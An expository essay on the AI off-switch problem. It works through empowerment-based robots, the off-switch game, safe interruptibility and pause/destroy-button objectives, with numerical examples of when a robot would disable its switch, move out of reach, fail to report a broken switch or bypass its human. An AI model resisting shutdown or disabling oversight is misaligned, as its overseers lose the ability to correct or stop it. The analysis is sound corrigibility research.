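A person who works beside a robot sometimes needs to stop it. A robot that is switched off can neither act nor perceive, so it has no more empowerment than a dead companion. The basic example therefore also applies if the player holds a remote control instead of a gun. The 2016 dungeon had no off switch, so what follows is an inference from the definitions, not a reported result.

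Suppose the robot also has a third choice. It can disable the switch and keep all five of its possible outcomes. If it considers only its own empowerment, its choices are worth:

| Human model | Leave the switch working | Move out of range | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Uniform-random | 1.86 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Trust | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |

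Under the worst-case and uniform-random models, the robot does best to disable the off switch or, if it can't, to move away from the person who holds it. Trust removes both incentives. A single press takes the robot from full empowerment to zero, so the trust function excludes the press from the forecast even when the robot is in perfect condition. By contrast, it excludes a shot only when the companion is nearly dead.

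The tie in the last row does not protect the switch, though. If cutting the switch's cable gave the robot a sixth outcome, disabling the switch would be worth 2.58 bits, and the trusting robot would cut the cable. If the switch broke, the robot would have no reason to repair it or tell anyone, because its forecast contains no future in which someone stops it.

The last row also assumes that trust covers the whole forecast, but the 2016 rule doesn't apply trust to the human's moves during the steps over which the program computes empowerment. If the human has a one in five chance of pressing the switch during those steps, the robot's next sensor reading reveals the robot's action only four times out of five, and its empowerment is 0.8 × 2.32 = 1.86 bits. Disabling the switch would restore 0.46 bits. A designer could remove the incentive to disable it by extending trust to those steps, as Guckelsberger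 and colleagues recommended for coordination.

The 2016 companion also valued the player's empowerment, which gave it another reason to leave a switch alone. Suppose the player has five actions, including pressing the switch, and can perceive whether the companion is on. If the switch is disabled, pressing it is the same as idling, so the player has four distinguishable outcomes instead of five. A working switch therefore adds 0.32 bits to the player's empowerment, or 0.16 points at the 2016 weight of 0.5. The risk of a shutdown reduces the companion's other two terms, worth 0.76 points in the earlier example, by 0.76 points under the worst-case model, 0.15 under the uniform-random model and nothing under trust. A trusting companion would keep the switch working, a worst-case planner would disable it, and a companion using the uniform-random model would be nearly indifferent.

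This is a better argument for trust, but the score does not depend on whether the option it preserves can stop anything. A button that made the companion beep would be worth the same 0.32 bits to the player. The companion would also be preserving an option that it expects the player never to use.

### Staying within the human's reach

Salge and Polani proposed a more direct incentive for a robot to stay under a person's influence. Their *human-to-robot transfer empowerment* measures how much the human's actions can change what the robot perceives, which is the reverse of the 2016 companion's transfer term.

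In the simulated room, where a robot shuts down when it gets too close to a person, this quantity was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. There, the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it or leave it running by stepping away. The robot's own empowerment began to drop in the same ring, because the person and the robot cannot both fully control where the robot ends up.

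This is one reason Salge and Polani usually prefer to measure influence from the human to the robot. The term used for the 2016 companion could give a robot a reason to take control away from people.

Their other reason concerns how people and robots influence each other. A person can affect a robot directly, for example by pushing it, or the robot can notice what the person does and respond. The robot can strengthen this second kind of influence by responding more reliably. Strengthening the robot's influence on the person in the same way would require the person to respond more reliably to the robot, and Salge and Polani think people should not have that burden.

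In a second simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was highest some distance away, where the robot had a clear view and was outside the shutdown zone. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn how such a robot reacts and direct it with simple gestures.

A robot that maximised transfer empowerment would have a reason to stay within reach of a remote control. But transfer empowerment depends only on how consistently the robot responds, so a robot that always sped up at the signal to stop would score as well as one that always stopped. And if nobody can switch the robot back on, its transfer empowerment is zero after a shutdown, so the robot gains from having an off switch available but loses when someone uses it.

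Salge and Polani intended to combine this term with the human's empowerment and the robot's own, and the human's empowerment could penalise a dangerous response. But they also conjecture that a robot that looked far enough ahead would preserve itself for the human's sake, since a broken robot can't help anyone. The same reasoning would give it a motive to resist shutdown.

They also criticize kill switches, because stopping at once can cause harm when a robot is doing something vital or has to act to prevent damage. For example, a robot holding up a heavy beam should put it down before it turns off. That is a good argument for designing the stop carefully, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the robot stops.

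### When a press is evidence

All the robots so far lose something when a person stops them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that can gain from it. This robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
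- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The value of waiting depends on the human model:

| What the robot assumes about the human | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stops it only when the action is bad (rational) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | Wait |
| Never stops it (trust function) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Either |
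| Stops it half of the time, at random | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Act |
| Stops it only when the action is good (adversarial) | 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | Act |

The random and adversarial models again lead the robot to bypass the human, and the trust function again produces a tie. Only the robot that expects a rational human has a reason to wait. It trusts the human to stop it when they should, whereas a robot using the trust function assumes they won't stop it at all.

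Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns which it is from the human's choice, but would learn nothing from a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the right decision with probability c, waiting in the example is worth

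0.6c − 0.4(1 − c) = c − 0.4

Waiting is better than acting when c is above 0.6. More generally, suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1, and the robot believes with probability p that it is worth +1. If p is at least one half, the robot should wait only if c is greater than p, meaning that the person is right more often than the robot's own best guess.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

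Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if corrections were random. If people were more likely, on average, to allow worse actions, the first term would be negative and the robot would never wait.

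One objection is that some people shouldn't be able to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The formula sensibly has the car ignore the toddler, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also ignore a competent adult.

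Suppose the human in the example is right 80% of the time. A robot that correctly puts the chance of a good action at 60% waits and gets 0.4 on average. If it mistakenly puts that chance at 95%, it acts and gets only 0.2. A designer can't fix this by making every robot very uncertain, because a robot that is right 95% of the time would then get 0.75 by waiting instead of 0.9 by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations. Performance was best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

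The robot may also have other ways to learn what people want. If it could find out for itself, without error, whether the action was good, it could disable the switch, investigate, and act only if it was. This would be worth 0.6, compared with 0.4 for relying on a person who is right 80% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for robot strategies that work with a range of human behaviour, but they don't provide one.

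*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes another assumption explicit by having chance set the action's value at the start and letting only the human learn it. In practice, an operator may know no more than the robot about whether a plan will turn out well. The operator's decision is then worth much less to the robot, even if the operator is careful and means well.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

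A robot can learn by trial and error to avoid being shut down, without explicitly predicting what people will do. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, the average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

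Their solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The robot should then learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. After each action, two standard methods estimate the action's value as follows:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

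Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a robot discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.9, the immediate reward is 0, the best next action is worth 10, and an interruption forces the robot to take an action worth 0 instead. Q-learning records a value of 9 whether or not a person interrupts. Sarsa records 9 without an interruption and 0 with one, so frequent interruptions make the robot avoid the actions that precede them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

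The proof requires an emergency stop to fail sometimes early in training, because a robot that people always interrupt at the same point may never learn what happens after it. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets a press fail with probability 1/√n on the robot's nth visit to a situation, so it fails half of the time on the fourth visit and 10% of the time on the hundredth. This might be acceptable in a simulation, but not near people. A designer could instead make the button work every time and accept that the robot may never learn the best behaviour.

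Like the trust function, this method makes the robot plan as if nobody will stop it. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid interruptions, but also no reason to keep the button working. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the problem as one part of *corrigibility*, which means building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes in building it.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the robot the right rewards. If the rewards are wrong, the robot learns nothing from being interrupted and goes back to the same harmful behaviour. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an interruption is evidence that the robot has misjudged what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who study whether a robot has a reason to allow a shutdown, regard their approach as complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, which deals with whether shutdowns distort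 what the robot learns.

### A pause button but no destroy button

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that values an off switch because the switch gives people more power. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Enabling the pause button adds one bit to a person's power, because the person can then pursue each of their goals with the robot either paused or running. Enabling both buttons adds two bits.

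The robot assumes that the person will use the pause button with probability p at each step and the destroy button with probability q. If it enables only the pause button, it is paused for about a fraction p of the time. When both levels of power are high and the robot gives the future nearly full weight, enabling the button is worthwhile if

y + 1 − p(y − x) > y

that is, if p(y − x) < 1. With y at 100 bits and x at 90, the limit is about 10%. Heitzig and Potham found a limit of about 1/11 when they computed this case numerically.

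The destroy button has a much stricter limit because its effect is permanent. With the same values, a 5% chance of a pause at each step and future power discounted by 1% per step, their approximation implies that the robot will enable it only if q is below about 1 in 1,000. For most settings, the robot therefore leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It leaves both working if it expects people to use them hardly ever, and usually disables both if it expects people to pause it almost every time they can.

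A robot that was certain nobody would destroy it would leave the destroy button enabled, since the button would add to the person's power with no downside. A worst-case planner would disable it. But the trusting robot's tolerance again depends on the button going unused. The probabilities p and q also don't depend on what the robot does, so a press is not evidence that the robot has made a mistake.

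The more people rely on the robot, the less willing it is to let them stop it. If its help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, the limit on p would fall from about 10% to 2%. Heitzig and Potham (2025) likewise note that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable even the pause button. They argue that it would do so only if that increases people's power overall, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable.

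This reply is convincing only if the robot estimates its own usefulness correctly, and a person is most likely to need the button when that estimate is wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, leading to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

They also suggest making the robot plan for the possibility of breaking down or becoming corrupted. Planning for a breakdown should discourage it from making people dependent on it, which would reduce the loss from a pause. A robot that expects it might work against people could also have a reason to leave them a way to stop it, though the analysis of the two buttons doesn't include this possibility.

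The same robot sometimes asks people to confirm a command before it obeys. Suppose a person must choose between two actions, makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step and discounts later success by 1% per step. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted is 89%. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 96%, but a second lowers it slightly because of the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake. One confirmation is sensible before an irreversible action, but a robot that asked for one before an emergency stop could injure someone while it waited.
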